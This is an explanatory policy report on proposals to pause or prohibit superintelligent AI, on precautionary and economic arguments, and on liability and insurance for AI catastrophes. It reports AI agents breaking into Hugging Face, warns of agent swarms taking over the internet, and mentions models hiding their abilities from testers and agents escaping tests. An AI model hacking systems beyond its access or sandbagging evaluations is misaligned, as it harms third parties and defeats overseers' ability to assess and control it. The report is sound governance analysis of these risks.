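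The two positions may be connected. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, published by Just Security, argues that a government unwilling to make broader safety rules may be left with only private, one-off orders. The Biden rule had many critics, but companies could read it in advance. CAISI already tests frontier models before release, so the government has a source of evidence. But as Hoefer notes, it has no published standard linking test results to particular restrictions, and other developers cannot tell from Anthropic's case what kind of bypass would lead to restrictions on their own models.

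## Proposals to prohibit or slow the development of superintelligent AI

The June order took two finished models off the market. Campaigners, scientists and eventually the developers' own staff have asked governments to step in earlier, before anyone trains a system that people might be unable to control. Their proposals differ widely in what they would stop and what would end the restriction, though news reports tend to group them together as calls for a slowdown.

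### A pause, a prohibition and a slower pace

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the first such demand in March 2023. The signatories of its open letter (reposted as *FLI open letter*, Stein-Perlman, 2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "verifiable" but, as Fortune (2023) pointed out, did not explain how anyone would verify it. If the companies refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

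The signatories gave two different accounts of when development could resume. A six-month pause would end on a set date, regardless of what anyone had learned by then. But they also wrote that developers should build more powerful systems only "once we are confident" that the effects will be good and the risks manageable, which could take far longer. No pause took place, so nobody had to resolve the difference.

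Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense in 2023. The models of the time could not act coherently in the world, deceive people to any great extent or carry out cyberattacks, so developers could not have used the extra months to study those dangers. He compares trying to study them in those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

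FLI's second demand, published on 22 October 2025, was for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Bloomberg Law reported it the same day in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The prohibition would have no fixed end date and would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". FLI's press release, now listed on its website as Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The Center for AI Safety counted over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates.

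The signatories do not all agree on what they signed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, presented it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. Russell is right that the prohibition is conditional. But the signatories named nobody to decide when scientists agree or which public has to approve, so the prohibition works much like a ban because nobody has the authority to lift it.

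FLI cited its own survey of Americans as evidence on public support. In it, 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported the status quo of unregulated development. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, inferred from the second figure that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, since a person can want some regulation and still want to win the race.

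A ban on superintelligent AI would be difficult to enforce because nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce a system that beats all humans at most mental tasks. A government would have to use a proxy, such as computing power or test scores, and would probably block some models that fall well short of superintelligence.

The third demand came from employees of frontier developers, who published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta signed it (Nolan, 2026). Within days there were 1,324 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026). The signatories feared that AI systems that automate AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control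 the results.

In an open letter, frontier lab employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, as quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. As thezvi points out, they did not ask anyone to change pace yet, which makes the request a nearly pure example of anticipatory governance. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing" more precisely as controlling when developers in a given country, or worldwide, build AI above a specified level of capability.

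The signatories wanted new tools because no company can easily slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by racing, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if everyone slowed down. Sam Altman of OpenAI had also said that developers might have to pace themselves to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities.

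In September Amodei went further than the July statement and called for slower progress now, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a badly aligned swarm of agents might attempt. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it for safety research.

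Amodei's plan has three steps. First, developers give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, as some banks do for the regulators who supervise them. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step without waiting for anyone else. In November he proposed that Congress put similar ideas into law, including "speed limits" to stop AI from entirely taking over its own improvement.

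| Demand | What it would stop | What would end the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months, then confidence that the risks are manageable |
| Prohibition, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nothing yet | No restriction to end |
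| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Progress too fast for safety work to keep up | Adequate time spent on safety, confirmed by outside evaluators |

### The case for making developers prove safety first

The prohibition is based on the strong form of the precautionary principle. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) wrote on FLI's behalf in September that every country should license AI companies and make them "guarantee", before both development and release, that their systems are controllable and safe.

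In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström sets out the moral argument for this position. He imagines a taxi driver who asks a family whether to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. The family would refuse. He argues that a developer that releases a very capable model takes a similar gamble, except that it does not know the odds, puts eight billion lives at risk, and has not asked the people affected.

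Another argument for delay is that extinction is irreversible, whereas a society that postpones a safe technology can still build it later. Häggström cites the first nuclear test, in July 1945, as a precedent for taking such a risk. Physicists had considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and thought it very unlikely. A report on the question recommended further work, but the test went ahead while some doubt remained.

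Häggström accepts that no one can reduce risk to zero. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed that each person name a "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction they would accept in return for advanced AI, and put his own at 2 per cent. Häggström doesn't name an acceptable figure but warns against applying one to each model separately. If every release carried a 2 per cent chance of extinction, the chance of surviving them all would fall below half at the 35th release (0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49). He puts the current danger well above 10 per cent, a personal judgement that many experts would dispute.

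Consent is harder to apply to AI than to medicine, where each patient can refuse. If each of eight billion people could veto a technology, one objector could stop it, and Häggström concedes that progress would stop altogether. But without a veto, some people run a risk they never agreed to. He therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. The Future of Life Institute's condition of public support is a looser version of the same idea. But elections are national, and an American majority can't consent on behalf of Nigerians or Indonesians.

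People who would gain from AI have not consented to a delay either. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Häggström's side could answer that imposing a danger on someone is worse than withholding a benefit, which is how most people judge the taxi driver. That distinction seems sound for small benefits but is harder to accept when the benefit is a cure.

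Häggström concludes that developers should convincingly demonstrate that the risk is small before they release a model. He also thinks their present tests cannot do this, because no finite set of tests covers every situation, and a model clever enough to be dangerous may hide its abilities from the testers. Together, these claims amount to a ban on releases for now, since even a developer with a safe model might be unable to prove that it is safe.

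### Does international law already require action?

Druzin and colleagues argue that states have a duty under international law to regulate AI, even without a new treaty. Their argument depends on three premises: that precaution is a general principle of international law, that it extends to threats to human existence, and that the right to life covers such threats.

The claim about precaution is the weakest. International judges have treated the principle with respect but have been slow to call it binding. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body declined to decide its legal status in a dispute over hormone-treated beef. In 2011 judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only a trend towards making it part of customary law. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills on their shared river,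 that a precautionary approach might help interpret a treaty but did not reverse the burden of proof. So even if states must act with precaution, international law does not clearly require developers to prove safety first.

The precautionary principle's human-centered origins, which Druzin and colleagues point to, make it easier to extend from pollution to AI. It would be odd for the principle to cover damage to a river but not the deaths of everyone who lives beside it.

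The argument from the right to life has firmer support. The UN's Human Rights Committee said in 2018 that states must respond to reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including threats from private companies. But the committee was interpreting a treaty that China has signed but never ratified, and it cannot force any state to comply. Experts also disagree about whether extinction by AI is "reasonably foreseeable".

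Druzin and colleagues write that existing rules do not address AI as a threat to human existence. That was largely true when they wrote, but it is less so now that the European code of practice and California's SB 53 cover the loss of human control. A state accused of breaching the duty could cite such measures as evidence that it regulates AI. The argument therefore supports calls for some government action more than calls for a prohibition.

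### Dangers on both sides

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that a rule forbidding everything that might do serious harm also forbids precautions, because they can do harm too. For example, a country that gives up nuclear power for fear of accidents may burn more coal, which causes deadly air pollution. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some dangers and overlook others.

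In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026), two lawyers at LawAI, apply the precautionary principle to AI. They call the "hard" version of the principle bad policy because it ignores the harm that regulation itself might do. They do not object in principle to the European version, which weighs the downsides of acting against those of doing nothing.

A defender of precaution can reply that the rule should apply only to irreversible catastrophes. Coal smoke then doesn't trigger it, and the contradiction disappears. Sunstein himself later defended a special principle for catastrophes, and he accepts maximin in some cases where nobody can estimate probabilities.

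Even the narrower rule is hard to apply to AI. Winter and Bullock note that powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, and Aaronson defends his 2 per cent on similar grounds. If extinction is possible either way, someone has to compare the likelihoods, but people usually turn to strong precaution because they can't compare them. The comparison may still favour precaution, because developers would have to build a superintelligent system to create the new danger, while weaker AI tools might provide much of the protection against the old ones. FLI says it wants such tools for fields including medicine and energy.

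### Would the work move elsewhere?

Winter and Bullock also doubt that restraint in liberal democracies would lower the overall danger, because research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states. Anthropic reasoned the same way about its competitors when it dropped its general pledge to pause.

This is a strong argument against a ban in one country, but the prohibition that FLI proposes would apply worldwide. Its supporters have to explain how governments would agree on such a ban and detect cheating. Winter and Bullock wrote in April 2026 that a treaty prohibiting frontier development had no realistic chance in the near future, and that they would oppose one anyway.

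Amodei accepts part of their objection. He wants to keep advanced chips from China and protect models from theft so that American companies can slow down without losing their lead, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. thezvi believes the lead is larger than Amodei admits and that a slowdown would be manageable. He also asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause if every country joined it. If not, competition with China is not his real reason for rejecting one. Amodei gave two further reasons in his November essay, AI's benefits and his belief that people can build it safely, and either could apply even without rivals.

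### Does talk of catastrophe serve the industry?

Another objection is that AI companies talk about future harms to draw attention away from present ones, such as discrimination and deepfakes, and then present themselves as the only people able to control their inventions. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, makes this argument and compares AI executives with tobacco executives in the 1950s, whose companies played down a present harm by asking for more research.

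Kayser-Bril's best evidence is what executives did after the 2023 letter. Elon Musk signed it and founded an AI company the same year. In September 2023, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the industry's warning about extinction and, seconds later, praised American companies' voluntary rules. Kayser-Bril offers no direct evidence of a plan, and suggests that executives probably just noticed that the story worked.

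In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026), a programmer who signed the July statement, answers that everyone he knows who signed it is sincere. This doesn't fully answer the charge, because a sincere warning can still be convenient for an employer. A better reply is that many people calling for a prohibition have no AI company to protect, and a prohibition would end the most ambitious part of the industry's business. Europe also passed its AI Act after the warnings began, and the act covers discrimination as well as systemic risk.

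The objection is stronger against proposals to slow development than against proposals to prohibit it. Amodei published his essay shortly before Anthropic's stock market debut, and a leading company may benefit from rules that slow everyone equally, which is a reason for outsiders to check the terms. Amodei accepts this. He wrote in November that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

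### When slowing down pays

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu, who signed the prohibition statement, and Todd Lensman model how fast an economy should adopt a technology that makes every sector using it more productive but may also enable serious misuse. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that the technology is harmless. In their model, the best policy is to start slowly, in the sectors where misuse would do the least damage, and speed up as confidence grows. Companies left to themselves move too fast because they do not bear all the damage.

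This result depends on three assumptions: the damage grows with the power of the technology, some sectors cannot return to the old technology after a disaster, and people learn something by waiting. The first two also imply that, if the possible damage is large enough, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more *slowly*, because more is at stake once the economy depends on it. The third assumption is the most doubtful for AI. If people can discover the dangers only by using the systems, they learn little by waiting, which was Amodei's objection to a pause in 2023. Because the model concerns the use of a technology, it supports keeping AI out of risky sectors more directly than stopping a training run.

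In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones models a society in which each year of running AI makes everyone richer but might also kill everyone. Society chooses when to stop and keeps the gains it has made. In his main example, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent annual risk of extinction, and a year of life is initially worth about six times a year's consumption.

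That value, *V*, starts at 6. Another year of AI brings a gain equal to 10 per cent of a year's consumption and a loss equal to 1 per cent of *V*. Continuing is worthwhile as long as *V* is below 10 (0.10 > 0.01 × *V*). As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them compared with staying alive, so *V* rises. How soon it reaches 10 depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them.

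| | Each doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction | Each doubling adds half as much as the last |
|---|---|---|
| *V* when consumption is *c* times its starting level | 6 + ln *c* | 7*c* − 1 |
| Consumption when *V* reaches 10 | 55 times the starting level | 1.57 times |
| Years before stopping | 40 | 4.5 |
| Total risk of extinction | 33% | 4.4% |

The same technology therefore justifies accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction or almost none, depending on an assumption about human preferences. In the second column, no amount of wealth could raise satisfaction by more than a sixth, so people have little reason to take the risk. If the annual risk were 2 per cent instead of 1, the limit on *V* would fall to 5, below its starting value of 6, and society should never begin.

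In Jones's model, a slowdown can also help if it lowers the danger per unit of progress by enough to make up for the wait. If a slowdown halves growth in the second column to 5 per cent a year and the annual risk also halves, people reach the same wealth later at the same total risk, so the slowdown has no benefit. If safety research instead cuts the annual risk to a quarter of its original level, reaching 1.57 times the starting level takes 9 years and carries a total risk of about 2.2 per cent instead of 4.4.

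Jones assumes that one decision-maker controls the technology and can switch it off without losing the benefits, which is optimistic in a race between companies and countries. He also found that people should accept much more risk if AI lengthens their lives, because dying of cancer is as bad for a person as dying in a catastrophe. That reasoning covers only people alive now, and anyone who also cares about later generations would stop sooner.

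### What governments did in the autumn of 2026

On 4 September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged frontier laboratories to agree immediately on a common framework for pacing AI development (New York State Assembly, 2026). Later that month, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing". President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Miotti (2026) called on governments to prohibit superintelligent AI without "waiting for another warning shot".

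The US and Chinese governments, the two that matter most for a slowdown, disliked Amodei's version of it. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump replied "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* accused Amodei of trying to preserve American dominance. Amodei's support for chip controls made the Chinese reaction likely.

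On 29 September Trump and executives of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) reports that each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, partly to stop them from hacking other systems, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator repeats the check, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the results.

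None of these commitments slows any company's AI development. The accord specifies no danger that would require a company to stop, and it has no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The signatories promised to meet regularly, work out standards themselves, and accept outside checks, which Amodei considers essential for verifying any later agreement on pace. But thezvi wrote in December that evaluators at the companies that had promised employee-like access were not getting all of it, partly because the companies wanted to protect trade secrets.

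On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" as far as the law allows. Under that usage, a prohibition on superintelligence would apply to all AI, including every chatbot. In October he also set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, with a report on risks and opportunities due within 120 days, around the beginning of February 2027.

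At a summit in Washington in September, U.S. President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents and to begin regular talks. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the newspaper that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

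An incident channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might mistake the break-in for a deliberate attack. Trump and Xi were due to discuss the channel again at an Asia-Pacific summit on 18 and 19 November. Just before that meeting, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

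## Strict liability and compulsory insurance, on the model of nuclear power

A ban or a licence requires someone to decide in advance whether an AI model is too dangerous. Under liability law, developers can go ahead but must pay for the damage they cause. A developer that expects to pay for a disaster has a reason to prevent it, even if no regulator can say how likely it is. The United States has governed nuclear power partly this way since 1957, and several researchers want to do the same with AI.

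### Paying for fault and paying for damage

Strict liability requires a victim to prove only that the defendant's activity caused the damage, whereas negligence, or fault-based liability, also requires proof that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. American courts apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities. *Your AI Breaks It?*, by the law professor Gabriel Weil, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, where the owner pays for injuries even after taking every reasonable precaution. Weil thinks frontier AI belongs in the same category.

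Suppose a developer can spend $2 million a year on a monitoring system that removes a 10 per cent yearly chance of a $50 million accident. On average, the system prevents $5 million a year in losses. Under strict liability the developer will buy it, because it would have to pay for the accident whether or not it had been negligent. Under a negligence rule it will buy the system only if it expects a court to find that a reasonable developer would have had one. If the idea is new and only the developer's engineers know that it works, a victim may never be able to prove that a reasonable developer would have used it. Strict liability therefore makes use of what the developer knows, without requiring a court or regulator to estimate the probability of an accident.

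The developer still has to estimate the risk, and a company that thinks a danger is imaginary won't spend money to prevent it. Trout (2024) warns in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risks. He would therefore require developers to buy insurance. An insurer with its own money at stake also estimates the risk, and the developer has to pay a premium now rather than face only a possible cost later.

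### How the Price-Anderson Act works

In the 1950s, American electricity companies were largely unwilling to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. At first, private insurers offered $60 million of cover per plant, and the government promised up to $500 million more. Congress later replaced the government's share with a pool that the industry finances.

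The plant's operator has to carry the insurance, which covers whoever is legally responsible for an accident, including a supplier of faulty parts. Many other countries go further and allow victims to claim only from the operator. Since 1966, operators under the American act have had to give up most of their defences, including the defence that they were not at fault, if the regulator declares an accident "extraordinary". *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes the act more loosely as imposing strict liability.

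The current amounts come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance for each site | Private insurers | $500 million |
| Industry pool | All 95 reactors in the scheme, up to $158 million each | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge on the pool | The same reactors, up to 5 per cent more | About $0.75 billion |
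| Further losses | Congress decides whether to provide more relief | No set amount |

The total is about $16.3 billion. Operators pay into the pool only after an accident that exceeds the first layer, and the Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that the cost then falls equally on all large reactors. Every operator therefore has a financial interest in the safety of the others.

The average premium for a site with one reactor is about $1.1 million a year for $500 million of cover. Ignoring expenses and smaller claims, that would fund one full payout per site about every 450 years. We can't infer the chance of a loss in the hundreds of billions from the premium, because insurers would not pay for losses above $500 million.

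The scheme has also produced a kind of private regulation. Trout describes how the insurers' engineers and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, regularly inspect the plants. When one electricity company ignored its warnings, the institute passed them to the company's board and the government regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania was a fairly mild test of the American system. Insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the $140 million then available. The Japanese government has put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster, including work on the plant, at over 20 trillion yen, roughly ten times the whole American fund.

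### Choosing who pays for an AI disaster

Trout would make frontier developers strictly liable, up to a cap, for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses. Liability would also be exclusive, so victims could not claim from anyone else. In the epidemic example, the developer would have to pay even though a software firm had weakened the safeguards. This is a simple answer to organised irresponsibility, because the payer is set in law in advance and nobody has to establish who was to blame.

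If only the developer can be sued, a supplier of genetic material has less reason to check its orders, even though doing so might be a cheap way to stop a biological attack. Trout cites research finding that developers are usually in the best position to prevent harm, especially as models become more autonomous. That seems right when an AI agent breaks out of a test, but less so when a criminal buys what he needs from several companies.

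Someone would also have to decide which events count as AI incidents. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over the definition, and the nuclear precedent supports this. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not declare even Three Mile Island an extraordinary accident, so the operator kept its usual defences.

### A loss too large for the company to pay

Liability law is much less effective when a company could not pay for the damage it might do. An example would be a developer whose model had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $10 trillion loss.

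| Who bears the loss | Most it can lose | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Society | $10 trillion | $10 billion |
| A firm worth $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $1 billion |
| A firm answerable only for $50 billion of insurance | $50 billion | $50 million |

If a safeguard costing $2 billion a year would halve the danger, society would gain $5 billion a year. The firm worth $1 trillion would save only $500 million a year and the insured one only $25 million, so neither has a financial reason to buy it. Strict liability doesn't solve this problem, because it removes the need to prove fault but the damages would still be larger than either firm would pay.

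A trillion dollars is also a generous estimate of what a developer could pay. Observers expected Anthropic to be worth more than that, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, but its share price would collapse in a catastrophe. The company had about $131 billion on hand before its stock market debut, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If that were all the victims could recover, Anthropic's expected cost in this example would be $131 million a year.

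Trout replies that bankruptcy already limits what companies pay, so a cap need not make them less careful. Lawmakers could set the cap well above what a developer could afford and require insurance for the full amount. He suggests that a cap far above $200 billion would reduce AI development without making developers more careful. When he wrote this in 2024, $200 billion was more than either OpenAI or Anthropic was worth. But for a company worth $1 trillion, a $200 billion cap would reduce its expected cost from $1 billion a year to $200 million. Less development would also be a benefit if the activity is as dangerous as the example assumes.

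Compulsory insurance could also stop a developer from operating, which liability alone cannot do. If the law requires cover and no insurer will sell it, the developer has to close. In *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a *Wall Street Journal* article reprinted by *Hindustan Times*, the head of the AI insurer Testudo says the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". A law requiring $50 billion of cover today would therefore work as a ban unless the government provided the cover, as it did for nuclear power in 1957, or the developers pooled their money.

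*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) proposes such a pool. Frontier developers would own a mutual insurer that enforced standards, reviewed incidents and paid for shared safety research. Rune Kvist co-founded a company that insures AI, so he has a commercial interest in the idea. The nuclear pool spreads its costs over 95 reactors, but there are only a handful of frontier developers. If six of them had to raise $200 billion after an accident, each would owe about $33 billion. That would give them a strong reason to check one another's work, though as rivals they also have secrets to protect.

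### Charging for the catastrophe in advance

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes making developers pay before a catastrophe happens, because their assets may be too limited to cover the damage afterward. A court would award punitive damages, or payments beyond the victim's actual loss, when a developer causes a smaller harm that shows it was also running an uninsurable risk.

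In the example, the developer should bear an expected cost of $10 billion a year. If these smaller incidents happen *q* times a year on average, each must cost the developer $10 billion divided by *q*. That is $10 billion for one incident a year, $100 billion for one a decade, and $1 trillion, everything the developer has, for one a century. If courts can trace only half of the incidents to a developer, these figures double. The proposal therefore depends on near misses that people notice, can attribute to a developer, and see fairly often. If near misses are too rare, the damages for each one again exceed what the developer can pay.

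The Hugging Face break-in partly meets these conditions. Hugging Face noticed the attack, but it learned who was responsible because OpenAI came forward. If admitting responsibility had meant paying $10 billion, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to keep quiet. The proposal is even less suited to an engineered epidemic. If an amateur tries to make a weapon with a model's help and fails, there is no victim who could sue, so the first lawsuit might come only after a catastrophe.

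Another danger, which Weil accepts in a comment on his proposal, is that companies might prevent the warning incidents without doing much about the catastrophic risk. He would therefore allow punitive damages only where the most cost-effective further measures against the smaller harm would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. Better containment of agents under test would qualify, but a filter that stopped a chatbot from making false statements about people presumably would not.

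The bigger objection is that someone still has to estimate the figure of 1 in 1,000. If experts' estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the right penalty for a yearly incident could be anywhere from $1 billion to $100 billion. A court would have to make the calculation that liability was supposed to leave to the developer.

American law would not currently allow such penalties anyway. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the break-in had cost Hugging Face $10 million (an invented figure), the punitive damages would probably have to stay below $100 million. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of Weil's case, acknowledges that current law greatly limits these awards, and it calls for a change. But the limit comes from the Constitution, so Congress cannot repeal it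 by passing an ordinary law.

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) responds to three scholars who thought liability should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil's case is weaker than theirs for the largest losses, because a developer could not pay them. It is much stronger for accidents that a developer can afford, where strict liability would spare victims from proving what went wrong inside a company they cannot inspect.

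### Making developers keep records

Victims could also prove more if developers had to keep more records. Drawing on four industries, *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers document their tests, safety measures and any unexpected abilities in their models throughout development, not just at release.

- **Nuclear power:** Records should show that managers deal with awkward evidence. Research on Japan before Fukushima found a "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge behind formal compliance.
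- **Aviation:** Makers of aircraft software have to document it throughout its life so that authorities can audit it.
- **Health care:** When a patient comes to harm, courts struggle to tell a doctor's mistake from a fault in the AI system, even though a human was supervising it.
- **Cybersecurity:** Companies report flaws in a standard form and repair them, but a dangerous ability that a model acquired in training may be much harder to remove.

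Kierans and colleagues argue that some of this is already a legal duty. In 1932 an American court held the owner of two tugboats liable for cargo lost in a storm because the boats had no working radio receivers. Most other tugs had none either, but a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo. A court could likewise hold developers to the voluntary AI guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, even if most of the industry ignored them. Those guidelines suggest having a plan to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk.

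To encourage better records, the researchers propose that a federal body certify developers and cap the liability of those that comply. They see Price-Anderson as proof that caps can encourage companies to adopt strict standards voluntarily. This misreads the precedent, because nuclear operators must hold a licence and carry insurance. The cap would also bring back the problem of limited assets. In the example, a certified developer might face $50 million a year instead of $1 billion, so certification would have to improve safety enough to make up for the weaker incentive.

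Developers could also become less candid in their records, since a plaintiff can use a memo that warns of a danger as evidence against them. In the Hugging Face case, a negligence claim is plausible because of the records of the warnings in May and June. A developer may avoid writing such warnings down if it can, which is a good reason to make the documentation compulsory and let outsiders check it.

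### The law in December 2026

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and abandoned it in early 2025. The directive would have kept fault-based liability but made fault easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and could have presumed a breach of duty if a company refused.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, once member states have written it into national law. A claimant must prove a defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not fault. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological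 harm), damage to property and the loss of private data.

The directive is less useful for the disasters that concern Trout and Weil. Only individuals can claim under it, so Hugging Face could not have done so. The research model behind most of the attack was also never on the market. The directive doesn't cover damage to property used only for business. A company can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed that defence. This defence is most likely to succeed when the danger is new and poorly understood, so the directive is least strict in the cases that call for precaution.

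The United States has no comparable federal law for AI. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue developers in federal court over defective AI systems. Several bipartisan proposals for audits, incident reports and tests before release had yet to become law as of late November 2026, according to Tam's legal briefing *United States*. A California law in force since January 2026 stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but the victim still has to prove the rest of the case.

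American courts have decided little about liability for harm caused by AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue the chatbot company Character.AI under product liability law over her son's suicide, but the parties agreed to settle before trial. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) found few precedents on whether the developer or the user should pay for harm caused by a rogue agent, or on how careful a developer has to be.

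This makes the Trump administration's position rather awkward. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks have argued that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. In October, a White House task force ordered developers to report incidents immediately or face unspecified consequences. A month later, it urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least 12 months, because the fear of penalties might stop companies from reporting (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*). Developers would still have a reason to stay silent, since the agencies cannot waive private lawsuits. But the reversal shows how hard it is to punish near misses and also learn from them.

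### What insurers will cover

Insurers have been pulling back from covering AI in ordinary business policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for much of the American market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Insurers don't necessarily use the exclusions they file. AIG, one of the largest insurers, told a state regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its own, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*.

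Other insurers are moving into the market. Munich Re sells cover of up to $50 million for errors by AI models. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* reports that Cowbell plans to start selling a policy on 1 January 2027 for small and medium-sized firms that use AI agents. Leading cyber insurers now state explicitly that they cover AI, though often for much less than the policy's overall limit. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) gives the example of a $5 million policy that might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim.

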